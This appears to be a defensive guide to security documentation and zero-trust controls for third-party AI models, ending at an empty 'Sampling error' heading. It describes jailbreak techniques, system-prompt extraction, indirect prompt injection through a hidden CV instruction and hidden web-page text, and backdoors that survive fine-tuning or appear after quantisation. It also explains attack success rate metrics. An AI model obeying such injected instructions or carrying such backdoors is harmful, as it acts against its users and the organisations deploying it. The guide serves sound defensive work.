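# Security documentation for third-party AI models, and the controls to add when the model is not trusted

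## Third-party models and what zero trust means for them

Many organisations build products on AI models that somebody else trained. A bank may license a model that flags suspicious payments, and a recruitment firm may send CVs over the internet to a language model and ask for a score. The *supplier* is the organisation that trains, modifies or distributes a model for others to use, and the *integrator* is the organisation that builds the model into its own product or process. One company can be both. For example, a software house that builds a chatbot on another firm's language model is an integrator in its dealings with that firm and a supplier to its own customers.

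An integrator has to know how the model behaves when somebody deliberately attacks it, but the supplier has most of this information. What the supplier shares about attacks, tests, results and known weaknesses is the model's *security documentation*. Because this documentation may be incomplete or wrong, the integrator also has to decide how far to rely on the model once it is running. For that decision, security engineers have borrowed *zero trust* from network security, an approach that checks each request instead of granting access based on origin or location. Security documentation and zero trust are as relevant to predictive models, such as the classifiers in spam filters, as to language models, which produce text and can operate other software.

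### Online service, download or embedded component

An integrator's options for securing a model depend heavily on how the model is supplied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, grades releases by the access they give. At the closed end, customers use the model through a single application or call it from their own code through an application programming interface (API). Some suppliers also let customers fine-tune the model through the API, which means training it further on their own examples. At the open end, anyone can download the model's *weights*, or parameters, which are the numbers set in training that turn an input into an output. Sometimes the training data and code can be downloaded too. For an integrator, these grades reduce to two cases, an online service or a download. A model can also arrive inside a bought product, such as an office suite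 with a writing assistant, where the vendor has already integrated it.

| Arrangement | What the integrator can inspect | What it can change | What it can monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online service | The inputs it sends and the outputs that come back | Its own instructions and settings; in some services the model's behaviour, through fine-tuning that the supplier runs | Its own traffic |
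| Downloaded weights | The files and every parameter, but seldom the training data | Everything, including the safeguards | Everything its own copy does, if it builds the logging |
| Model embedded in a product | The product's outputs, and whatever the contract opens to audit | The product's settings, and the data and accounts the product can reach | Traffic at its own boundary, and any logs the vendor provides |

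A supplier that hosts its model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). These controls protect the integrator when the supplier spots an attack, but they also mean that the model behind the interface can change after the integrator has tested it.

The supplier loses all of these controls once the model is downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that anyone who holds the weights can easily switch off external filters. They can also remove built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. The integrator's main concern is who now provides the controls. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, a report on joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, says that models behind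 an online service frequently come with guardrails and monitoring, while open-weight models often come as files alone. An integrator that moves from the service to the download may therefore lose protections it did not know it had. It may also learn of new attacks later, because the supplier has no central point from which to observe downloaded copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests using indirect signals instead, such as abuse of comparable hosted systems.

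Integrators can inspect the least when a model is embedded in a product, and sometimes they don't know which model it is. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that work with third parties can blur who is responsible for what. Its guidance, co-signed by agencies of seven other countries, advises organisations to identify subcontractors and to write audit rights and limits on the use of their data into the contract. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, recommends giving such vendors limited access and the minimum of data, and reviewing that access regularly. These controls apply to the product's surroundings, which are about all a buyer can control when the product is sealed.

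A supplier can offer the same model under different arrangements. Alibaba releases the weights of Qwen3-32B under a permissive licence and also charges for running it on its own cloud, an example that *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) examines. A test result for "the model" may therefore come from the hosted version with the supplier's filters switched on, so an integrator who downloads the weights needs to know which version the supplier tested.

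### Why a model differs from other bought software

Access to a model's weights gives an integrator much less insight than access to an ordinary program's source code. A reviewer can trace what source code will do with a given input, and a digital signature then ties the reviewed version to the installed one. Weights contain no rules that a reviewer could trace this way. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a preprint without peer review, observes that a model takes its behaviour from training data, so examining its code cannot establish its integrity. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, adds that a model's outputs are reproducible but hard to measure in advance for arbitrary classes of input.

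Two checks remain, and both have gaps. A signature or hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) confirms that the integrator holds the file the supplier published, but according to the Australian guidance, it reveals nothing about changes made before publication. Testing has a different limit. According to the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Tests show how the model responds only to the inputs somebody tried, and an attacker will look for others.

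Language models add a further difficulty because they receive instructions and data in one stream. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares this with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because the developer joins the instructions and the outside content into a single prompt, and the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all of it.

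David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a system that scores CVs for recruiters. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which a language model reads instructions hidden in content and follows them against its user's interest. David C accepts that developers can make the attack harder, for instance by marking off the outside content, but he thinks it very possible that there will never be a complete fix. He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy of computer security, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf.

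A classifier doesn't follow instructions, so it isn't vulnerable to prompt injection. But its output still depends on its input, so a spammer who can send many messages can keep rewording them until one gets through.

### Zero trust in its original setting

Organisations used to defend their networks at the perimeter. A firewall kept outsiders out, and anyone logged in on the inside had broad access, so an intruder who got past the firewall could move between machines with little to stop them. The Jericho Forum publicised the case against this design in 2004, and John Kindervag, an analyst at Forrester Research, later coined the term "zero trust".

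The standard text on zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes zero trust as a set of ideas for enforcing "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organisation regards as compromised. Least privilege means that each party gets only the access its task requires. A *subject*, which may be a person or a program, requests a resource. A policy decision point determines whether to grant the request, and a policy enforcement point opens or blocks the connection. The paper contrasts this with an airport, where passengers pass one security check and are then trusted throughout the boarding area. Zero trust makes the trusted area as small as possible by moving the checks close to each resource.

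Their seven tenets, in condensed form, are these:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. All communication needs protection, including traffic inside the organisation's own network.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs.
4. A dynamic policy decides on access, using the state of the requester and its device, past behaviour, and circumstances such as the time or a reported attack.
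5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all its assets and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the organisation keeps re-evaluating them while access lasts.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about assets, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its policy.

Rose and colleagues present the tenets as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach, and they do not claim that zero trust stops every attack. A malicious employee in the personnel department can still open the personnel files, but a policy engine that keeps an access history may detect when a clerk who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day opens more than 100.

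*Zero Trust for AI Systems* criticizes the NIST text for not mentioning model files, the origin of training data or attacks on a model in use. That is broadly fair, but Rose and colleagues do warn in the NIST text of a similar problem, in which an attacker tricks a software agent into a task that the attacker has no right to perform. They were writing about agents that administer security systems, two years before the term "prompt injection" appeared. Their definition of a subject also includes applications and other non-human entities, so it covers a model that requests a file or calls a tool.

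### Hostile input, manipulated model, compromised model

Distrust of a model can mean several things, and an integrator that does not separate them is likely to rely on one control where it needs several. The CV system shows how these meanings differ.

If the firm assumes only that the inputs may be hostile, it should expect some candidates to put text in their CVs that is meant for the model instead of the recruiter, and it should apply its controls before a CV reaches the model. It can remove text that a human reader would not see, mark the CV as separate from the firm's instructions, limit the number of submissions and log what it receives. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

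Some hostile inputs will get through, so the integrator should also assume that the model has already obeyed one. Filters can't help at that point, and the possible damage depends on what the model is able to do. NCC Group advises developers to treat any model exposed to an attacker's input as that attacker's agent, and to trust it no more than the least trusted source it has read. If a model's prompt combines the developer's fixed text, a user's question and public product reviews, the model should be trusted no more than an anonymous reviewer. The same limit applies to a second model that reads the first one's summary.

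The controls for this case belong in an *enforcement point*, separate, ordinary software behind the model that allows or blocks an action. In the CV system, it would accept a score for the current CV but refuse a request to open another candidate's file. ANSSI and BSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a joint paper by the French and German cybersecurity agencies, likewise recommends restricting access rights and having humans supervise critical decisions.

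An enforcement point cannot correct a false score, though, because it is supposed to let scores through. Someone has to read the CV before the firm acts on the score. Predictive models mostly fail in this way, since all they do is produce predictions. NCC Group gives the example of an oil processing plant where a model monitors sensor readings for danger. Other mechanisms must be able to stop the process when the model fails to detect a problem.

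All of these controls rely on the assumption that a model fed only trusted material will behave. NCC Group relies on it too when it permits a model with sensitive functions to read trusted sources. The assumption fails if somebody has tampered with the model, for example by planting a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present), or if training has left the model with a tendency to overstep its task. A tampered model that scores CVs might favour every applicant who names a certain college. A filter would find no instruction in the CV, and the score would pass the enforcement point as a legitimate output.

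To protect against a compromised model, the integrator needs controls on the model itself. It can verify where the model file came from, run the model in an isolated environment, test every new version before approving it, and monitor for unusual behavior. It can also limit what the model may do, even when every input comes from the integrator's own staff. File checks and isolation require a downloaded copy. Customers of an online service can only use testing, monitoring and limits on what the model may do, so those limits matter more for them.

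### Why documentation from an untrusted supplier still matters

A supplier's security documentation can be useful to an integrator even if the model may be compromised. It guides the integrator's testing and choice of controls, and it gives the model no access to anything. The zero-trust policy engine that Rose and colleagues describe draws on many sources, including threat-intelligence feeds that an outside service usually controls, and the organisation decides how much weight to give each source. An integrator can treat the supplier's documentation the same way.

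Believing a supplier's claim of strength is also riskier than believing its admission of weakness. Suppose a supplier reports that its model often follows instructions hidden in long documents. The integrator tests that case early and adds a confirmation step before any sensitive action. If the report was mistaken, the integrator has lost some time and convenience. But if the supplier wrongly claims that its model resists such instructions, and the integrator drops the confirmation step as a result, an attacker can use every tool the model has. An integrator can therefore add controls on the supplier's word alone, but it should have its own test results before removing one.

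Much of what the supplier knows would be very hard, perhaps impossible, for an outsider to find out, such as what went into the training data and which attacks the supplier tried, in which languages and with which filters running. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to choose models whose documentation lists training data sources and known limitations. It also provides questions to ask vendors, such as how they make sure that nobody has maliciously modified the model.

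If a supplier can't say whether a model resists an attack because nobody has tested it, the integrator can record the missing test as an open risk. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA want organisations to record the integrity of an unsigned model in the same way. The integrator then designs its controls as though the attack would succeed. If the remaining risk is more than the system can tolerate, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model.

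## Which attacks the documentation must cover

An integrator can notice a missing test only if it knows which attacks the supplier could have tested. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, catalogues these attacks under standard names. It sorts them by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker interferes, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Three goals apply to any system. An attack on integrity makes the system give a wrong output that suits the attacker, an attack on availability keeps other people from using it, and an attack on privacy extracts confidential information about the training data or the model. For generative models, which produce text, images or other content, the catalogue adds a fourth goal, misuse, where a user gets around the owner's restrictions on the output. The catalogue leaves out ordinary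 break-ins to servers and networks, which belong in a supplier's general security documents.

Each class has a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. Suppliers should quote these codes because guides use the names differently. The 2024 edition of *Generative AI Models*, a guide from Germany's BSI (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues), counts a user's attempt to get a model to break its rules as an evasion attack, while NIST puts it in a separate class. Suppliers should also give the name beside each code, because NIST has reported an error on a page of Vassilev and colleagues' index.

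An integrator may also want to know whether anyone has carried out an attack in practice. MITRE, a US research organisation, collects such cases in a public catalogue called ATLAS. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) write in *SAFE-AI* that ATLAS draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams (testers who play the attacker), and that it covers tactics from reconnaissance to impact. Some cases are stronger evidence than others. In one cited by Vassilev and colleagues, somebody submitted many similar ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-identification service, and caused it to misclassify that family of ransomware. Another they cite, an attack on Proofpoint's email filter, was a demonstration by researchers. A supplier can take its list of attack classes from NIST and use ATLAS to check that its tests include methods attackers have used.

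### Evasion

An evasion attack makes a deployed model give a wrong output by altering its input rather than the model itself. For example, printed spectacle frames can make a face-recognition system identify the wearer as somebody else. The attacker must be able to submit or alter an input. Knowing the weights helps a great deal, because the attacker can then calculate which small change to the input will move the output furthest. Without the weights, the attacker can estimate this from repeated queries, or train a substitute model and develop an attack on it that may also work on the original.

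Real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. The identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some with masks or pictures of other people. A supplier that tests only mathematically optimised changes would miss these attacks.

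The supplier can reduce evasion through adversarial training, which adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data, but this usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. The integrator can limit queries, hide confidence scores and send doubtful cases to a person. The supplier should document the kinds of alteration it tested, what the attacker knew, how often the attacks succeeded and how much accuracy the model lost on ordinary inputs.

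The alterations should also be ones an attacker could make in the integrator's setting. A fraudster can split a payment or change its timing, but usually can't change how long the bank has held the account. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks designed for images often produce impossible inputs when researchers apply them to constrained data such as network traffic. Strong results on photographs are therefore poor evidence about a model that processes payment records.

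### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak requires only ordinary user access. Alt and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose developer has told it to write only harmless, factually correct text. The chatbot refuses to write a news article claiming that cats are dogs, but complies when the user poses as a teacher who needs a fictional text for a translation class. Jailbroken output can mislead people or help someone injure others, and the integrator is responsible for what its product wrote.

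Vassilev and colleagues attribute manual jailbreaks to two weaknesses. The first is that the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse, which attackers exploit through role-play. The second is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than general training, so the model can interpret a request in a rare language or an unusual encoding but fails to refuse it when it should. Attackers can also have another language model write and refine the attempts, or approach the forbidden request gradually over a conversation.

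Suppliers can filter inputs and outputs and train models to resist jailbreaks, and integrators can add filters and suspend abusive accounts. The supplier should report which languages, encodings and conversation lengths it tested, whether it used automated attacks, and which filters were running. A supplier of a closed service should also test attacks developed on open-weight models, because some of them also work on closed models.

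The same techniques can extract the developer's hidden instructions. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60 per cent of such prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Suppliers should report this result separately because a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may still disclose its instructions.

### Indirect prompt injection

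In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to use the product, only to have write access to something the model will read. This is also true of the doctored CV, but here the victim is often the product's legitimate user. Alt and colleagues describe a web page with hidden text. When a visitor asks a browser assistant to summarise the page, the hidden text leads the assistant to suggest that the visitor enter an email address in a form. The attacker can then use the address for phishing.

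An attacker can do more through a model that has tools. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an injected instruction could make an email assistant forward private messages or send copies of the malicious email to everyone in the user's address book. If the product retrieves documents from a knowledge base, one crafted document can be enough to steer its answers.

The supplier can train the model to give outside content less authority than its user's instructions. Since no complete fix exists, the integrator still has to limit what the model can read and do. The supplier should report test results for each type of content and list the tools and defences that were active during the test. An integrator can learn little from results in a plain chat window about how the same model will behave with access to a mailbox.

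### Poisoning and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, the training code or the weights. Ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal general damage, but the damage may affect only a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is harder to notice because ordinary tests are unlikely to contain its trigger. For example, an attacker could add photographs of people wearing a particular pair of sunglasses to a face-recognition dataset and label them all as one employee. Anyone who later wears those sunglasses may pass as that employee.

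Tampering with a dataset can be easy. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The real incidents they describe involved Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and VirusTotal, whose models all kept learning after release.

Only the supplier can protect the original training. It can restrict access to the data, verify downloads against published hashes and filter out suspicious records. An integrator that fine-tunes the model, or lets it learn from users, has to protect the data it adds in the same way. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove an existing backdoor, since researchers have built backdoors that survive it.

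The supplier should report where the data came from, who could alter it, which checks it ran, whether it started from another organisation's model, and whether the model still learns from use. It should also identify the exact version it tested, because many integrators run a *quantised* copy, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and computation. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a language model looked benign at full precision and became harmful after quantisation, so a clean test of the full-precision model would not have protected an integrator who ran the quantised copy.

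### Theft of the model or its training data

In model extraction, or model theft, an attacker who needs only query access uses a model's answers to build a copy of it. Alt and colleagues describe an attacker who submits many texts to an expensive language model, collects the summaries and uses them to train a cheap competitor. The copy is rarely exact, but it may perform the task about as well as the original.

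Extraction first harms whoever paid for the training, including an integrator that has fine-tuned the model on its own data. It also helps with other attacks, because an attacker can study the copy unnoticed. The supplier of a hosted service can limit and monitor queries, although Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get around both measures. The supplier should report exactly what the interface returns, what limits and monitoring it applies, and whether the weights have ever leaked. If the weights are already public, an attacker can steal only private modifications to the model.

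Other attacks target the people or companies in the training data. *Membership inference* determines whether a particular record was in the training set. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's record was in the set reveals their diagnosis. Training reduces a model's error on the records it learns from, so in the simplest method, the attacker concludes that a record was in the set if the model's error on it is below a threshold, such as the average error on training records. Some versions use only the model's predicted labels.

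In *training-data recovery*, an attacker obtains the content of the training data. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain language models reveal information such as email addresses at rates above 8 per cent, though they may attribute it to the wrong person. Whoever trains or fine-tunes the model can remove sensitive records beforehand or use *differential privacy*, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the trained model. A parameter called epsilon sets this limit, and a larger epsilon gives weaker protection. A supplier that claims to have used differential privacy should therefore state the value of epsilon. It should also report the results of any recovery attempts and the kinds of personal or confidential data it used. Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction.

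### Inputs that exhaust resources

Some attacks use inputs that make a model consume far more time or computing power than normal. Vassilev and colleagues call these energy-latency attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) calls them sponge attacks and reports that they are becoming more common. The attacker only needs to send queries or, with a language model, plant text that the model will read. For example, the attacker could add an instruction to a document telling an assistant to repeat a long task before it answers. Users then wait or lose the service, and the integrator may have to pay for the computation.

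The supplier can cap the length of inputs and outputs, and the integrator can set time limits, spending limits and a maximum number of tool calls. The supplier should report its caps and the slowest and most expensive cases it found.

### The threat-model statement

A test result means little without a description of the attacker. This description is the *threat model*, and the supplier should attach one to every result. Vassilev and colleagues provide most of the vocabulary for its four parts:

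1. The goal is the outcome that counts as success, for example "a stolen card pays for goods".
2. Knowledge ranges from full access to the weights, through access to output scores, down to the final outputs alone. There are stages in between, such as knowing the model's design but not its weights.
3. Capability is what the attacker can change or use, such as training data, weights, source code, inputs, or documents that the model reads.
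4. The budget covers queries, computing power, money and working time.

NIST's scheme has no separate heading for the attacker's budget, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that tests may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could exploit. Appel notes that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that security measures work by raising the cost. If a supplier omits the budget, the integrator cannot judge whether an attack would be worthwhile to an attacker.

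Suppose a bank licenses a model that gives each payment a risk score and declines those above a threshold. A fraudster at an online checkout learns only whether the payment went through, so the relevant results are those for attacks that use only the model's outputs. The number of attempts also matters. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. If the bank blocks a card after five declined payments, 1,000 declined attempts would use up 200 cards. That is probably too many for a lone thief, but a gang with thousands of stolen card numbers would have enough.

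Suppose the bank starts showing the risk score to merchants. A fraudster who registers as a merchant can then see whether each change to a payment brings it closer to approval, even while the bank is still declining it. The earlier test results would understate this danger, so the bank needs tests in which the attacker sees the scores.

If the supplier publishes the weights, the fraudster can prepare the attack without sending the bank any trial payments. Limits on attempts then offer little protection, and the bank needs results from tests in which the attacker had full access to the model. If the bank has privately fine-tuned the published model, the fraudster has only the original weights, and the bank should ask how well attacks on the public version transfer to modified ones.

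In this example, the bank's own access to the model does not affect which results apply. The bank might see every score while the fraudster sees none, or it might use a hosted copy of a model whose weights anyone can download. Results for a stronger attacker are always useful as a worst-case estimate if the test was competent, but missing tests of a stronger attacker cannot be replaced with results for a weaker one.

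### Minimum coverage for four kinds of model

NIST does not rank the attack classes by product, so the grades below are a judgement based on what each kind of model reads, returns and can do.

| Attack class | Image classifier | Fraud-scoring model | Chat model | Model that uses tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | Essential | Essential | If it classifies or filters content | If it classifies or filters content |
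| Jailbreaks | Not applicable | Not applicable | Essential | Essential |
| Indirect prompt injection | Not applicable | Not applicable | If it reads files, web pages or retrieved text | Essential |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Model extraction | If the weights are private | Essential unless the weights are public | If the weights are private | If the weights are private |
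| Training-data recovery and membership inference | If the images are personal or confidential | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Resource exhaustion | If other processes wait for its answer | Essential if payments wait for the score | Essential | Essential |

Extraction ranks higher for the fraud model because criminals with a copy could test payments on it without the bank seeing. Privacy tests are essential for that model because it was trained on customers' transactions. Resource exhaustion deserves particular attention for a model that uses tools, since each unnecessary step can trigger more paid operations.

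A product may fall under more than one column. If a chat model accepts images, the supplier should test attacks that use text, altered images, and both together. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attack on one type of input can succeed even when the other inputs are intact. If a class of attack does not apply, the supplier should say so and explain why, so that the integrator knows the test was not simply forgotten.

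### What researchers study and what practitioners fear

Suppliers who rely on the research literature are likely to cover these classes unevenly. In a review of earlier studies, Appel reports that most attack research concerns evasion, whereas practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft.

Practitioners' worries are an imperfect guide to how often attacks occur. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training. But the integrator has few ways to discover or repair a poisoned model, so it depends more on the supplier's account for poisoning than for evasion, which it can test itself. The documentation should therefore describe the training data, even if it covers evasion at length.

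A supplier can attack the finished model and publish an evasion rate. No comparable test can establish that nobody altered the training data or copied the weights, so much of the evidence on poisoning and theft has to be records of where the data came from, who had access and what monitoring was in place.

Surveys can also miss newer attacks. Appel's list of the six most common types contains poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing and two kinds of inference about training data, but not prompt injection. A supplier that worked from this list would leave out a class of attack that the documentation must cover for any model that uses tools.

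Suppliers also cannot count on customers to ask about gaps in the documentation. Appel cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24 per cent had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned, including poisoning and evasion. Suppliers should therefore report on every class of attack without waiting to be asked, and write "not tested" where they have no result.

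## How resistance to attack is measured

Suppliers that have tested a class of attack usually report the result as a percentage. Two suppliers can both report 5 per cent and mean very different things, depending on how many tries the attacker had, how many cases the test contained, and who decided whether an attack had worked. An integrator needs each supplier's definition before it can compare their figures.

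### Robust accuracy

For a classifier, the usual measure of resistance to evasion is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change of size at most ε. For a model f and n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ:

robust accuracy at ε = (number of inputs i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) / n

When ε, the largest change allowed, is 0, robust accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. The size of a change, ‖δ‖, can be measured with different norms. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 can be invisible, while an ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can ruin the picture. An integrator therefore cannot use a supplier's robust accuracy figure unless the supplier also reports the norm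 and ε.

Nobody can try every possible change to an input, so the true figure usually lies between an upper and a lower estimate. Testing with an attack gives the upper one. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds small changes that break 350 of those 900. Robust accuracy is then at most 55 per cent, because a better attack might break some of the remaining 550. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that when an attack fails on an input, the tester learns only that this attack found nothing.

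A *certificate* is a mathematical proof that no change up to a given size alters the model's answer on a particular input. If the supplier can certify 400 of the correctly classified images, robust accuracy is at least 40 per cent. Other images may also be robust, since most practical methods sometimes fail to certify an input even when no change of that size would alter the answer. In this example, the integrator knows that robust accuracy is between 40 and 55 per cent and should plan with the lower number.

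### Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

Cohen and colleagues studied *randomised smoothing*, which turns an ordinary classifier into one that comes with certificates. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input and adds fresh random noise to each. The original classifier labels every copy, and the commonest label becomes the answer. The noise follows a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, the supplier chooses. If a noisy copy receives the winning label with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 size below

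R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 1.28 for p = 0.9.

The formula comes from a worst case. An attacker's change δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance ‖δ‖. Cohen and colleagues prove that, among all classifiers that give the winning label to a share p of the original cloud, the share falls most for the one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ(z) is the area under the bell curve to the left of z. The label therefore keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

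Suppose a supplier smooths a road-sign classifier with σ = 0.5, and the classifier labels 930 of 1,000 noisy copies of one photograph "stop sign". The observed 93 per cent may be higher than the true rate, so the supplier uses a lower confidence bound. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the bound is about 0.90, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could change one pixel value by 163 of its 255 steps, or 1,000 of them by about 5 steps each, and the answer would remain "stop sign". The smoothed classifier's *certified accuracy* at r is the share of test inputs that it gets right with a radius of at least r.

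The certificate covers only ℓ2 changes within the radius. Cohen and colleagues prove that Gaussian smoothing cannot guarantee anything beyond that radius if the tester knows only p about the classifier. A sticker on the sign or a crop of the photograph will usually exceed the radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes research on other kinds of noise, which certify regions of other shapes, but an attacker has no reason to stay inside those regions either. The method may not make sense for a payment record, because adding random noise to a merchant category does not produce another merchant category.

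The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an integrator that downloads the original weights and runs them once per image has no guarantee. A smoothed classifier declines to answer when the vote is too close, so an attacker can sometimes force it to abstain with a change slightly smaller than the radius. An abstention may be all the attacker needs if it stops a production line or sends a case to a busy clerk.

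### Success per attempt and per scenario

Tests of language models seldom use robust accuracy because there is no agreed way to measure the size of a rewording. They count successful attacks instead. A *scenario* is one goal in one setting, such as getting a model to comply with a particular forbidden request, or using a hidden instruction to make an email assistant forward the mailbox. The attack success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The attack success rate per scenario, at K attempts, is the share of scenarios in which at least one of K attempts succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that published rates are usually per scenario, although the name "attack success rate" suggests a rate per attempt.

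If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has an independent p = 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of K = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. An attacker can automate these attempts with a simple script.

The calculation fails if some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks always succeed in 1 per cent of scenarios and never in the rest. The success rate per attempt is still 1 per cent, but a hundred attempts at each scenario succeed in no more scenarios than one attempt does. The table shows how the results for three models with the same single-attempt success rate diverge as the number of attempts increases.

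| Pattern behind a rate of 1% per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every scenario falls with a chance of 1% per attempt | 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| One scenario in ten falls with a chance of 10% per attempt; the rest never fall | 1% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| One scenario in a hundred always falls; the rest never fall | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

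Real models seem to be uneven in a less regular way. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, attacked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 1,000 times on each of 159 harmful requests. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals succeeded less often on the first attempt than one that uses a trained model to generate adversarial endings for prompts. By 15 attempts the random attack was ahead, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 93 per cent of the requests, compared with 75 per cent for the other attack. A supplier that tested only single attempts would have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order for a persistent attacker.

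A thousand attempts per scenario are expensive, so Feng and colleagues also worked out how to predict the rate from fewer. They assume that the chances of success are spread across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from the number of successes on each request. If n attempts break a share S(n) of the scenarios, the prediction for a larger number N is

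S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

where α describes how thickly the requests cluster near a zero chance of success. If 100 attempts break 40 per cent of scenarios and α is 0.3, then 1,000 attempts should break about 70 per cent. Using 100 attempts per request, their predictions for 1,000 missed by 1.7 percentage points on average. The simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^K, missed by 12 points. It treats a request that survived 100 attempts as one that can never fall. The estimate of α holds only for the attack, model, grader and set of requests that produced it, and it describes an attacker who repeats one method without learning from the refusals.

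Unequal numbers of attempts can also make a comparison worthless. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier study in which one jailbreak had a success rate of 89 per cent and another 31 per cent on the same model. The first jailbreak was counted as successful if any of 392 responses passed the grader, while the second was judged on a single response. When they sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random, 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. Many published jailbreaks score lower than that on the same model. The published scores come from different graders than the 83 per cent figure, so they are not strictly comparable with it, but Chouldechova and colleagues reasonably conclude that a new attack should have to beat repeating the unmodified request.

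A supplier should report the attack success rate for each scenario at several attempt counts, such as 1, 10 and 100, and define an attempt, because a ten-message conversation could count as one or ten. If the supplier also publishes the number of successes for each scenario, an integrator can calculate the rate for the number of attempts its own service allows. A service that suspends an account after five suspicious requests needs the rate at five times the number of accounts an attacker can open.

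### Sampling error

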